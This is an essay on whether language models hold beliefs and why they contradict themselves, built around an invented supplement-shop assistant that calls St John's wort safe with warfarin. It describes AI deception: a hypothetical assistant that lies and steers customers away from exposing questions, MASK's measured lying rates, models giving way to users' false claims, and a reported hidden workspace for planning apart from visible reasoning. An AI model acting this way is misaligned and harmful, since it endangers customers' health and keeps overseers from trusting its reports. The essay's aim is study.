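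A model's training determines whether it does anything wrong by contradicting itself. Coherence norms are rational requirements on how beliefs fit together, such as not believing both a claim and its denial. They apply to people because we try to represent a world that contains no contradictions. A model that has only been pre-trained learns from the writings of people who disagree with each other, so contradictory outputs may be what its data supports. Such a model is neither rational nor irrational. A model fine-tuned for truthfulness, however, is subject to coherence norms and can violate them.

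Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument, that a model can't know anything because it only predicts text. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, but we still track the truth in some areas, and a model might likewise track truth because that helps it predict text. They would say a pre-trained model had beliefs if it had a representation that met their four conditions. Hofweber and colleagues could accept that the representation tracks truth and still deny that it is a belief, because it could be false without anything having gone wrong. If the shop's assistant was fine-tuned for truthfulness, as many chat assistants are, it passes this test on either view.

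### Reading strength of belief from the next word

Coherence norms also apply to degrees of belief, so Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure these in a language model. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and look at how probable it makes each reply. Let as(p) be the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" or "sure", and let ds(p) be the total for replies that dissent. The model's degree of belief in p is then

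cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing by the sum of the probabilities of assent and dissent leaves out replies that don't answer the question. Suppose someone asks a model whether St John's wort weakens warfarin, and the model gives a probability of 0.57 to assenting, 0.03 to dissenting and 0.40 to something else, such as advice to ask a doctor. Its degree of belief is 0.57/0.60, or 0.95.

This definition allows a model's degrees of belief to be incoherent. A model might have a degree of belief of 0.9 that the herb weakens warfarin and also 0.9 that it doesn't. The Brier score, which measures inaccuracy, shows why this is a defect. To calculate it, we square the difference between each degree of belief and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), then add up the results. One of the two claims is true and the other false, so the model scores 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. If it had a degree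 of belief of 0.5 in each, it would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which is less inaccurate whichever claim is true. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of degrees of belief, some coherent set is more accurate whichever claims are true, so a believer that aims at the truth has reason to be coherent.

It is hard to tell whether a particular contradiction shows that a model is irrational. A fine-tuned model still retains what it learned from contradictory text, so its inconsistent answers may instead show that it learned its data well. To distinguish these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues suggest training a model from scratch on text whose consistency the researchers control.

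The measure also captures only what they call revealed belief, the belief a model shows when it answers questions. They say it won't work for a model that has learned to lie, because such a model's answers can differ from what it believes. We therefore can't use it to determine whether a model is lying.

### Minimal cognitive agents

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, suggests that we could treat language models as minimal cognitive agents, which have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps few other mental features. He thinks this is plausible because belief is a fairly "shallow" concept, which we apply based on how something behaves, without much concern for its inner workings. Mental imagery is a deeper concept. Some people who report having no mental images still do well on tasks such as mentally rotating objects, and we say that they manage without imagery rather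 than that they have a different kind of imagery.

A model's beliefs would differ from ours. A model loses much of what it picks up in a conversation when the conversation ends, and its beliefs may lack the strong feelings that people often have about theirs. But human beliefs vary too. People with Capgras delusion think that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, but they don't work out what else this would imply. Egan suggests that such delusions are halfway between belief and imagination, and that attitudes can be more or less like beliefs along many dimensions. Shevlin applies this idea to language models. The dimensions might include how far a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other information in reasoning, and how much feeling it carries.

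On this approach, when a model contradicts itself, we can say in which respects its state is less like a typical belief. This is more informative than calling the model in between, though Shevlin doesn't work out how to weigh the dimensions against each other. He also thinks we should speak of deceit only when a model shows a stable pattern of behaviour across contexts, so one pair of conflicting answers would not be enough.

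### The view that no belief is present

Some critics deny that language models have any beliefs, usually on the grounds that a model only predicts the next word. Shevlin replies that we can describe almost any complex system at several levels. Explaining how a model computes its next word doesn't rule out that it has beliefs, just as explaining how nerve cells in the skin respond to cold doesn't rule out that a person feels cold.

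Other doubts are harder to answer. The philosopher Grindrod argues that a model's words can be about the world because the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and things outside it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that even if this is right, it leaves open whether the model uses the mapping intentionally, and so doesn't justify attributing mental properties to the model. The paper finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

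A demanding theory of belief could also exclude language models. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory, beliefs have particular psychological features, such as making people uncomfortable when they meet contrary evidence. Shevlin thinks language models are unlikely to have these features, but he doubts that this settles whether they have beliefs. Insects and vertebrates detect light with different kinds of cells, and we can study either vertebrate vision or animal vision in general. Similarly, we can study either human belief or whatever humans and language models have in common.

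Someone who denies that models have beliefs can still use the predictions that talk of belief makes possible. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* concedes that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

### Two assistants with the same answers

We can compare these criteria using the two invented assistants from the access tables. They give the same answers, but during the sales chat the fragmented assistant's degree of belief in the interaction is 0.2 and the liar's is 0.95. The table shows whether each assistant believes in the interaction during that chat.

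| Criterion | Fragmented assistant | Liar |
|---|---|---|
| Belief*, as written | At most partly | At most partly |
| Belief*, with an exception for lies | At most partly | Yes |
| Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions | No, if its representation marks the interaction as false | Yes, if its representation marks the interaction as true and guides the lie |
| Hofweber and colleagues' measure | Only weakly | Only weakly, which is wrong |
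| Minimal cognitive agent | To a low degree | To a higher degree |
| No belief in any model | No | No |

As written, the five conditions for belief* treat the two assistants alike. Both deny the interaction when a customer asks about it directly, and neither mentions it where it is most relevant. The lying assistant therefore doesn't count as believing* that the interaction exists, even though it is lying about it. Schwitzgebel says the conditions could be refined, and the obvious refinement is to excuse departures from them that come from a motive to hide a belief, as he does for people. An investigator would then need the kind of evidence that distinguishes Joe, who lies about his beer, from Geraldine, whose motive affects what she thinks about her son.

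The requirement that denials be rare raises another problem. If only one in a thousand conversations about the herb takes place in a shop like this, the model could deny the interaction to every customer there and still count as believing* in it overall, because its denials would be rare. To avoid overlooking these customers, we have to apply the conditions to each setting separately, much as in an access table.

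The measure based on the next word gives the same result for both assistants, but for a different reason. Suppose that each gives a probability of 0.1 to assenting in the sales chat and 0.4 to dissenting. Their measured degree of belief is then 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which is correct for the fragmented assistant but far too low for the liar. Surprisingly, if both assistants aim at the truth, the fragmented one violates the coherence norms because its beliefs conflict across settings, while the liar satisfies them because its beliefs are perfectly coherent. A purely pre-trained model would not be open to criticism at all, since its job would be to predict reassurance in a shop and a warning in a pharmacology quiz.

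On the graded approach, the liar's state is more like a typical belief than the fragmented assistant's is, because it still combines with other information during the sales chat. For instance, the liar steers the customer away from a question that would expose the lie. The liar and the fragmented assistant both call the herb safe in one sales chat after another, so a stable pattern of false answers would not distinguish them.

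Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions distinguish the assistants most clearly, provided that the investigator's probe works in both settings. If the probe shows that the assistant marked the interaction as false during the sales chat, the assistant was not lying about it, but its advice to the customer was still dangerous.

If no language model has beliefs, neither assistant knowingly said anything false, and neither had fragmented or in-between beliefs. But the shop's developers would still have to find out whether the pharmacological information was missing from the computation that produced the sales answer, or was present and helped produce the denial.

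## Experiments on contradictory answers in language models

The shop's developers could start by asking the assistant the same question many times, in several wordings and settings. If it has one settled belief about St John's wort and warfarin, its answers should agree, apart from occasional slips, as long as it has learned nothing new and has no reason to mislead anyone. If its beliefs are fragmented, its answers should be consistent within each setting but differ between settings. If it is in between believing and not believing, or has no belief, its answers may change with the wording or from one attempt to the next, without a clear pattern.

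The invented numbers in the table show how often each assistant might answer "yes" if an investigator asked it 100 times, in each wording, whether the herb weakens warfarin.

| Assistant | Quiz, wording A | Quiz, wording B | Sales chat, wording A | Sales chat, wording B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One belief | 96 | 95 | 97 | 95 |
| Fragmented | 96 | 95 | 4 | 6 |
| No settled belief | 70 | 25 | 35 | 80 |

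A lying assistant would produce the same numbers as the fragmented one, and a model with no beliefs could produce the same pattern by predicting what people write in each setting. An assistant that answers "yes" half the time in every column may have a single, steady degree of belief of 0.5. An orderly pattern doesn't rule out in-between belief, because Juliet's reactions to her students are also predictable.

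### One number behind sixteen answers

The best evidence for a single belief comes from Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They tested whether one hidden number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict the model's answers. Nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three subjects. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

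Three of the prompts asked how likely something was. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet on the diagnosis. Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden number from the answers about likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse.

A single number can encode any behaviour at all if the formula that links it to the answers is flexible enough, so they used a simple formula. If z is the model's degree of belief that a patient has the disease, then

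logit Pr(screen | z) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The researchers estimated α and β separately for each prompt. Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes the model more likely to recommend screening.

Smolin and Wilder measured success partly by AUC ("area under the curve"). If we pick at random one patient the model chose to screen and one it didn't, AUC is the probability that the prediction was higher for the first. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. They report an AUC above 0.90 for the most capable models. In their detailed results, highly capable models score between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure that extends AUC to answers with more than two options, and weaker models score much lower.

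If a model had one belief for reporting probabilities and another for making decisions, adding a second hidden number should have improved the predictions. The researchers tried this for every model and subject, and it made almost no difference. This is evidence against separate beliefs for reporting and deciding, at least in these tasks.

AUC measures only whether the predictions are in the right order, so a model can score well and still give answers that seem to conflict. Smolin and Wilder wrote several versions of each decision, all of which should lead to the same choice. For example, a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the probability of disease is above a third. Another prompt told the model to screen anyone whose probability was at least a third. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept the bet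 than to screen a patient under the instruction.

Such a model might have a degree of belief of 0.4 that a patient is ill, and need at least 0.33 to screen but at least 0.5 to bet. It would then say "yes" to screening and "no" to the bet. A contradiction between settings can therefore come from one belief and two thresholds for acting on it. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

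These results are less informative about a model that changes its answer to please a customer. Every prompt gave the model the relevant facts about the patient or the game and asked it to reason before giving a considered judgment. The shop's assistant, by contrast, has to recall pharmacology from its weights while acting as a salesperson.

### How MASK looks for a belief

MASK, the benchmark that treats some contradictions as lies, puts models in roles where a false statement would be useful. Ren and colleagues collected 1,500 examples and tested 30 models. Each example has a pressure prompt, such as a request for a press statement that would read better with a false claim in it. They avoided prompts that offered new evidence for the claim, since a model could then honestly change its belief.

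To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask it about the same claim three times without pressure. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions. Another language model reads the answers and records what each implies about the claim. If the answers to the neutral questions conflict, or the model doesn't know, MASK records "no belief" and doesn't count the pressured answer as a lie. If the neutral answers agree and the pressured answer contradicts them, the pressured answer counts as a lie.

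Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These models have since been replaced, but the method matters more here than the rates. The researchers also found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which they take as evidence that models have beliefs. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that more capable models are more coherent.

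The consistency checks screen out the disorderly pattern in the table's last row but not fragmented beliefs, because all the neutral questions resemble a quiz. Our two invented assistants would both pass the checks and then call the herb safe in the sales chat, so MASK would label both of them liars.

The way MASK treats unclear cases also affects comparisons between models. Its honesty score is 1 minus the share of all examples in which the model lies, so an example recorded as "no belief" counts the same as an honest one. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 60% of the claims and a large one on 90%, and each contradicts those beliefs half the time. The small model would lie in 30% of the examples and the large one in 45%. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power scored lower on honesty, and this effect could explain part of that result. They also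 calculate lying rates that exclude the unclear cases.

They offer two further reasons to think that MASK detects lies. In one experiment, after GPT-4o answered under pressure, they released it from its role and asked whether its answer was true. Its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the clearly honest or dishonest cases. But a fragmented model would probably pass this test too, because the follow-up question puts it back in a quiz-like setting, where it can read its earlier answer and recognize that it is wrong.

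The other reason concerns motive. The researchers asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and calculated how much more each model valued the honest ones. Models that valued honesty more gave false answers less often. This is expected if the false answers are lies, while fragmentation gives no particular reason to expect it. However, the evidence is only a correlation across models, and training that discourages false statements could make models both value honesty more and give fewer false answers, without any model having lied.

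### Correct answers under interference

Models also abandon correct answers when there is no obvious reward for doing so. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Adding misleading material to the conversation reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model reliably named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but changed its answer when other speakers in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis.

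That drop is much larger than most drops in the paper's main experiments, which tested four models and used several kinds of interference. In some, other speakers stated the wrong answer, while in others they only discussed true facts about the wrong person, without mentioning the question.

The difference between these two kinds of interference matters because only one of them gives evidence for the wrong answer. If several people tell you that the answer is Palis, you have some reason to change your mind, even if they turn out to be wrong, and a model with a single body of information might do the same. But true facts about Leibniz are no evidence that he did something Newton did. If they lead a model to answer "Leibniz", they have made the right name harder to retrieve or the wrong one easier, as cues do on an access table.

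Xu and colleagues thought that an answer would be more robust if the model also knew related facts. They gave each fact a score:

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it answers each of m related questions correctly. If it always gets the main question right and gets three related ones right 100%, 90% and 40% of the time, the score is about 0.71. When other speakers interfered, Qwen3 still correctly answered 82.4% of the questions in the top 35% by score, compared with 70.8% of those in the bottom 35%. Before the interference, it had correctly answered nearly all the questions in both groups.

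Thirty correct answers out of 30 therefore don't show that a model will use the information elsewhere. The same is true of the shop's assistant, however well it does on its pharmacology quiz. The developers would learn more by also asking it which other drugs the herb affects and what happens when warfarin stops working.

Asking Qwen3 to reconsider its answer raised its accuracy under interference in the bottom group from 70.8% to 83.5%, which suggests that the correct answer was often already available to the model. Reasoning before answering helped less reliably. When the misleading material came from a source such as a blog or an academic paper, reasoning lowered accuracy in the same group from 75.2% to 59.3%, perhaps because the model reasoned from the misleading text rather than from what it had learned in training.

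It is harder to say whether these models are fragmented. An accuracy of 33.8% could mean that the model gives a steady right answer to a third of the questions and a steady wrong answer to the rest, as a fragmented believer might, or that it gets every question right about a third of the time. To distinguish these possibilities, we would need repeated answers to each question under the same interference.

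Developers can reduce the problem through training. Xu and colleagues taught a model 100 facts it hadn't known, then trained it to answer the same way whether or not other text surrounded the question. When surrounding text interfered, the model's accuracy averaged 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. The ordinary methods had taught the model most of the facts, but it often failed to use them when the surrounding text changed.

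### Statements and bets

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer case of answers that are stable within one task but conflict with answers in another. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They then gave the models the market's probability for each event and told them to bet in line with their beliefs.

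A model that assigns an event a 70% probability should bet on it if the market price implies 50%. Even a model that is bad at deciding how much to bet should choose the right side. None of the models chose the right side more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more often than not. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so they didn't generally misunderstand how betting works.

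Deference to the market doesn't explain the bets either. Suppose a model's own probability is p, the market's is m, and the model compromises by giving p a weight w between 0 and 1. Its new probability is m + w(p − m), which is still above m whenever p is above m. Deference can therefore make the model bet less, but it can't make the model bet on the other side.

Pal and colleagues ran the test twice with different instructions about how to value winnings. The directions of each model's bets had a correlation of about 85–90% between the two versions, so the models were not betting at random. The researchers conclude that the models' actions were consistent with each other but not with their stated beliefs. We would expect this if one fragment guided a model's forecasts and another guided its bets, as with Ron, who plays chess well but gives bad advice about it. Lying is an unlikely explanation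 because the models had no apparent reason to misreport their forecasts.

Smolin and Wilder found that a single number predicted both reports and bets, which seems to conflict with the mismatch that Pal and colleagues describe. Capability may explain part of the difference, because Smolin and Wilder's best models are newer and more capable, and their weaker models showed some of the same mismatch. But it may not be the whole explanation, because Pal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether its actions matched its beliefs. The two studies also used different tasks and had no models in common, and only Pal and colleagues showed the models a market price.

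How researchers ask for a belief can matter as much as whether they ask for a statement or a bet. PromptLayer's *Can AI Have Self-Doubt?* (2024) summarises work by Mondal and colleagues on the difference between the beliefs a model states and those its internal probabilities reveal. For instance, a model may correctly state that the chance of rolling a two with a die is 1/6, while the probabilities it gives to possible next words imply something else. Stories probably mention sixes more often than twos, so a model continuing a story about a die could favour a six for reasons unrelated to the chance of rolling one. The mismatch therefore need not mean that the model has two beliefs about dice.

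*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* compares what models say with what they do in a wider range of subjects, including ethics and the application of theories. In one pair of questions, a model might agree that all children should complete their education before starting work, but still guide a struggling student towards early employment when playing a school career counsellor. This is weaker evidence of divided belief than the bets are, because a counsellor could accept the general rule and think that this student is an exception.

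### Answers that change during a conversation

If a model has no settled state behind its answers, the answers might change even when the setting stays the same. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, looked for such changes with a version of the game twenty questions. A model had to secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions from a second model trying to guess it. After each answer, the researchers asked the model which number it had chosen, using a copy of the conversation so that their question didn't affect the game.

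In almost every game, the model changed its number at least once. The share of turns with a change ranged from 17% for Seed-1.6 to 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at 43%. When the models chose from ten named things instead of numbers, the rates were generally lower, from about 11% to 38%. The researchers had turned off random sampling for most of the models, so chance doesn't explain the changes.

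These models may never have chosen anything. A person who picks a number can keep it in mind, but the model has only its weights and the text of the conversation, which doesn't contain the number. When someone asks for it, the model may produce one that fits the answers so far. Luo and colleagues found that the problem went away when they put the chosen target in the conversation.

This is a good example of an absent belief, but it doesn't apply easily to the supplement case, because the assistant learned its pharmacology in training, before the chat began. The result would matter more if the question were what the assistant had privately decided to do, for instance whether it had decided earlier in the chat to hide the danger.

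Sokol and colleagues pressed models to give up basic facts, and the results may seem to show the same kind of instability. They put a fixed series of 20 challenges to eight models and later to eight successors. Some challenges appealed to friendship or trust, while others argued that a model can't really know anything because it only repeats its training data. The newer models often resisted the appeals to friendship, but the arguments about knowledge still worked on them.

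The researchers ran each conversation five times and used a strict measure of whether a model ever gave way. If turns were independent, a model with a 5% chance of giving way at each turn would have a 99.4% chance of giving way at least once in 100 turns. Turns in a conversation are not independent, so the true figure would differ.

Sokol and colleagues also report that the same routes led to the failures across models and runs, which looks more like dependence on the setting than disorder. Once GPT-4o had agreed that the Earth is flat, it described horizons as boundaries and a sun that circles overhead. Someone acting on a fragment of belief in which the Earth is flat would give a consistent picture like this, but so would someone playing along. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from the conversations alone whether a model lacks a stable belief or is accommodating the user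 without saying so.

Other experiments have found inconsistency on a smaller scale, among answers to closely related questions. We can expose it with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair by a person's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss, as Beth's bets in the quiz and the shop did. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) looks for Dutch books within a single task. GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 forecasting questions about each of 100 pairs of a stock and a day. Bets against its answers earned a guaranteed profit averaging about 0.2% of the money staked, and at least 1% in six of the 100 cases.

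The profits are too large to come from rounding, but they are tiny compared with Beth's loss. A model with one slightly inconsistent set of beliefs could easily produce them. Pal and colleagues found a larger problem when they asked models how likely a patient was to have diabetes, then revealed more of the patient's measurements and asked again. They also asked how likely those measurements would be with and without the disease, and used the answers to calculate what the new estimate should be. The models' new estimates differed from the calculated ones by up to 30% on average. For every model except GPT-4o, the new estimates predicted the diagnosis less well than the original ones.

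Some apparent disorder in models' answers has a traceable cause. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The models seem to have formed a view while they wrote and then kept to it fairly well. An investigator who saw only the final probabilities might have concluded that the answers varied for no reason. The result raises the question of whether the belief belongs to the model or to the instance that did the reasoning.

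### Hidden knowledge and information out of reach

Suppose the developers find the fragmented pattern, in which the assistant consistently warns about the interaction in the quiz and consistently gives reassurance in the sales chat. They still won't know whether the assistant can recall the interaction in the sales chat and hides it, or fails to recall it.

Removing only the sale would help separate the two, but none of these experiments changes only the model's motive. MASK changes the motive and the task together. Xu and colleagues and Pal and colleagues change the surroundings or the task and give the model no obvious motive, so their experiments show how often contradictions arise without one.

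Even if the developers removed the sale, they would have to assume something about how an assistant's information and wants produce its answers. In *Do LLMs have beliefs*, Wilder makes a point like Egan's about access tables, that any behaviour can look rational if the beliefs and preferences behind it are strange enough. He thinks we need some standard for how beliefs and actions ought to fit together before we can infer beliefs from behaviour. Any behavioural study must rely on such a standard to distinguish knowledge an assistant is hiding from information it failed to access.

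Researchers can learn more by looking inside the model. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, which draws on an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports Anthropic's finding that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and a separate, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Anthropic's Josh Batson gave this as an explanation of how a model can contradict itself.

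If the finding is right, it is more direct evidence of fragmented belief than any pattern of answers, because it concerns how the model stores or uses information. It would also help explain why a model might judge a statement correctly in a quiz but not use the same fact in conversation. But both mechanisms give the right answer about bananas, and The Decoder doesn't report how often they disagree on other questions. Separate mechanisms make contradictions possible, but the finding doesn't show that they caused any particular one.

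Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reports that Claude has a small internal workspace in which it holds and manipulates ideas without putting them into words. Far more computation happens automatically outside this workspace. Claude can use the workspace to plan strategies unrelated to its immediate task, and these plans are separate from the written reasoning that users see.

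This suggests that the shop assistant's answers can't show whether information about the warfarin interaction reached its workspace during the sales chat. The information might play some part in the automatic computation without reaching the workspace, in which case the assistant couldn't deliberate about it. If researchers found the information in the workspace, alongside a plan to keep the customer from learning about it, it would be very hard to argue that the assistant couldn't access it. A probe that detects the interaction somewhere in the model wouldn't by itself show whether the information had reached the workspace.

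## Whether contradictory answers come from a single believer

Fragmented and in-between belief can explain the assistant's two contradictory answers only if the same believer gave both. We tend to assume this because we call the speaker "the assistant" each time. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) asks what determines the meaning of "it" when a model runs in many copies and on changing hardware.

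Philosophers call this the individuation problem. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that it arises even for someone who thinks a model's beliefs are a useful fiction, because she still has to decide which outputs belong to the same mind. The main candidates for that mind are the trained weights, a single instance, the character the model presents, and the product the shop deploys.

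### Weights and instances

If the believer is the weights, the sales answer and the quiz answer come from the same believer. Its information is whatever the model learned in training and can produce in response to some prompt, which may be far too much to count as belief. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) treats training text as the work of many agents, each with their own beliefs and desires, and the model uses the context to infer which kind of speaker to write as. A suitable prompt could get the same weights to write as a toxicologist or as a herbalist who thinks drug interactions are a myth. If every such output revealed a belief, the weights would believe almost every claim and its denial.

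David Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he objects that a model is an abstract function, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that its behaviour varies too much to fit any coherent description. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation.

If the believer is an instance, the two answers come from different believers. Each can use its own context and whatever it can draw from the shared weights. The hardware makes little difference to which answers share a believer, since servers in different locations may process successive messages in one conversation, and a single chip can handle several conversations at once.

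Some products also switch models partway through a conversation, for instance when a question seems to need more reasoning. Chalmers would still count one speaker, because the new model takes over the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin would count two, because the new model has to reread the text and build its own internal states. If the shop sends sales chats to a cheap model and harder questions to a better one, the two answers may come from models with different weights. The developers should check whether the same model gave both answers before they look for fragmented beliefs within it.

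### Characters and products

Developers train most chat models to present a helpful assistant, and Beckmann and Butlin suggest that this character could be the believer. They define a "persona" as a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that is recognisable when it recurs. On one version of their proposal, a mind is the stretch of a single conversation in which one persona is active. On another, it is the set of mechanisms inside the model that shape its behaviour whenever that persona is active, in any conversation. On the second version, the sales answer and the quiz answer come from the same believer, provided that the assistant persona was active for both. That believer's information is what the model can use while the persona is active.

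Some evidence suggests that personas correspond to patterns inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activations of three models as they played 275 roles. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. In all three, the main dimension separated roles that resemble the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, from roles such as ghost and demon. However, the models were fairly small, and nobody has shown that the whole activation space divides neatly into separate personas.

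We also have to decide whether the shop's salesperson is a new persona or just a part the assistant plays. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which models convincingly played historical figures while their internal representations of truth stayed largely intact, whereas training that made models broadly malicious changed those representations more. The believer that answered the quiz may therefore also be present in the sales chat if the shop's instructions only give the assistant a part to play. But if the shop has retrained the model enough to change its representations of truth, the quiz answer may belong to a different believer.

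The product includes the shop's instructions, its ordering system and any records the model can consult. Murray Shanahan thinks the word "belief" fits larger systems like this better than it fits a bare model. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he points out that a simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water. A system with a camera or a web browser can find some things out and adjust what it does, as people and animals do.

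If the believer is the product, both answers come from it only if the quiz went through the shop's own system. Someone who quizzed the same model on another website was questioning a different product. The product's information can also include things the model never learned. If the product can consult a database of drug interactions, it has access to the warning about warfarin even when the model doesn't look it up.

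### Two answers in one conversation

Suppose the customer, after hearing that the herb is safe, says she is also studying for a pharmacology exam and asks how St John's wort affects warfarin. The assistant explains that it weakens the drug. When she asks again whether she can take the two together, the assistant again says it is safe.

On the instance view, one believer gave all three answers. When it gave the last one, its own correct explanation was a few lines up in the conversation, but when it first answered "safe", the interaction had not yet come up. An investigator who wants to show that the correct information was at hand therefore learns more by asking the exam question before the sales question, although this order also reminds the assistant of the interaction, which it might otherwise have overlooked.

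Some philosophers doubt that an AI's answers come from a single speaker even within one conversation. Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the computation to the next, which he considers too little to sustain a lasting subject. He calls the appearance of a lasting speaker the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also draws on internal states it computed for the earlier text. In one experiment they describe, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". Before it began the line, it internally represented the word "rabbit", which didn't appear in the transcript until the end of the line. This representation influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

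They also ran a small test on a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. They altered the stored states from its earlier replies and left the text unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original states and a "language model" every time with the altered ones. This is a preliminary result from one model, but it shows that earlier states can affect later answers directly. Birch could respond that these states add little, because a server can normally rebuild them from the transcript and the weights. Even so, earlier answers in a conversation influence later ones, while answers in a separate quiz have no influence on the sales chat.

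### How much division one agent can bear

Egan raises a similar problem for fragmented people. He asks how much division, and what kind, is compatible with a single thinking subject. In extreme cases, one agent might control a body during the day and another at night, or there might be no lasting agent at all. He doesn't think the boundaries are easy to draw.

Contradictory answers alone don't show whether there is one believer or several. Chalmers treats coherent beliefs as one mark of a good candidate for the believer, along with persistence through a conversation and being a single unified system. But if every conflict between beliefs meant there were two believers, Lewis would have been one believer on Nassau Street and another on the train, and nobody could have fragmented beliefs. We need signs of unity that someone can show while contradicting himself. Lewis could remember on the train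 what he had done on the street, he corrected his two pictures of Princeton once he compared them, and he presumably wanted to find his way in both places.

A single instance does fairly well on memory, since the whole conversation is normally available to it. Two instances don't share a memory of their conversations unless the product stores notes from one and gives them to the other.

An instance can also correct itself, as Claude did when it changed its answer from iron to cobalt, but it may not do so reliably. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, found that a model's truthfulness stayed steady over a conversation in some settings but mirrored its earlier answers in others, where one false answer makes further false answers more likely. Corrections don't pass between instances, so if the customer talks the sales instance out of its mistake,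 the next customer's instance starts afresh. Developers can correct every instance at once by retraining the model, but this is more like a school revising its textbook than a person changing her mind.

Common aims are harder to judge. Ward and colleagues tested for aims by changing a situation so that the supposed goal would be met anyway. If a model tells someone having a heart attack to call an ambulance, but suggests aspirin when an ambulance is already on its way, that is evidence that it was aiming to get one called. Fine-tuned models showed helpful and harmless aims more consistently than models with only basic training. Instances of the same fine-tuned model are therefore likely to share some aims, but each also takes on goals from its instructions, and only the sales instance has been told to sell supplements.

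Colleagues in a shop can also share aims, but they are still separate people. Without shared memory or mutual correction, the sales instance and the quiz instance are much more like Egan's day and night agents than like Lewis.

### A book, an actor or a fictional character

Josh Batson, the Anthropic researcher who described Claude's separate mechanisms for a fact about bananas, thinks it may be a mistake to expect one point of view from Claude. The Decoder quotes him comparing it to a book in which pizza is the best food on page five and pasta is the best on page 17. His answer to someone who asks what the book really thinks is "It's a book!" He also suggests that when Claude's answers change, you may no longer be talking to Claude "but something else".

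The comparison to an anthology suits a model that has only learned to continue other people's writing, since its contradictions may come from disagreements among those writers. It works less well for a chat assistant, which can read its earlier answer, combine it with what it learned in training and withdraw it. Nothing in an anthology revises one page in light of another. Developers also train the assistant to answer as one character, while an anthology's publisher doesn't train the contributors to write as one person.

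Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we think of a model as role-playing, and Ward and colleagues build on this idea. An actor who plays a dishonest salesman and later passes a pharmacology exam has not contradicted himself, because the lines belonged to the salesman. But if a shop hired the actor to advise real patients, we would ask what he knew himself. With a model, the role-play view leaves it unclear whose knowledge we would be asking about. As Beckmann and Butlin describe the view, the model is too unlike an agent to count as a believer, and its characters are too fleeting. However, researchers have found that models can play historical figures without much change to their representations of truth. This weakens the role-play view, because it suggests that something more stable underlies the characters.

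Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's words have no literal meaning, because the software neither intends to communicate nor follows linguistic conventions. We treat the words as meaningful in a game of make-believe, much as children treat a doll as a baby. We can still learn from the game if the chatbot's outputs are reliable, just as we learn from a pocket calculator that doesn't understand numbers.

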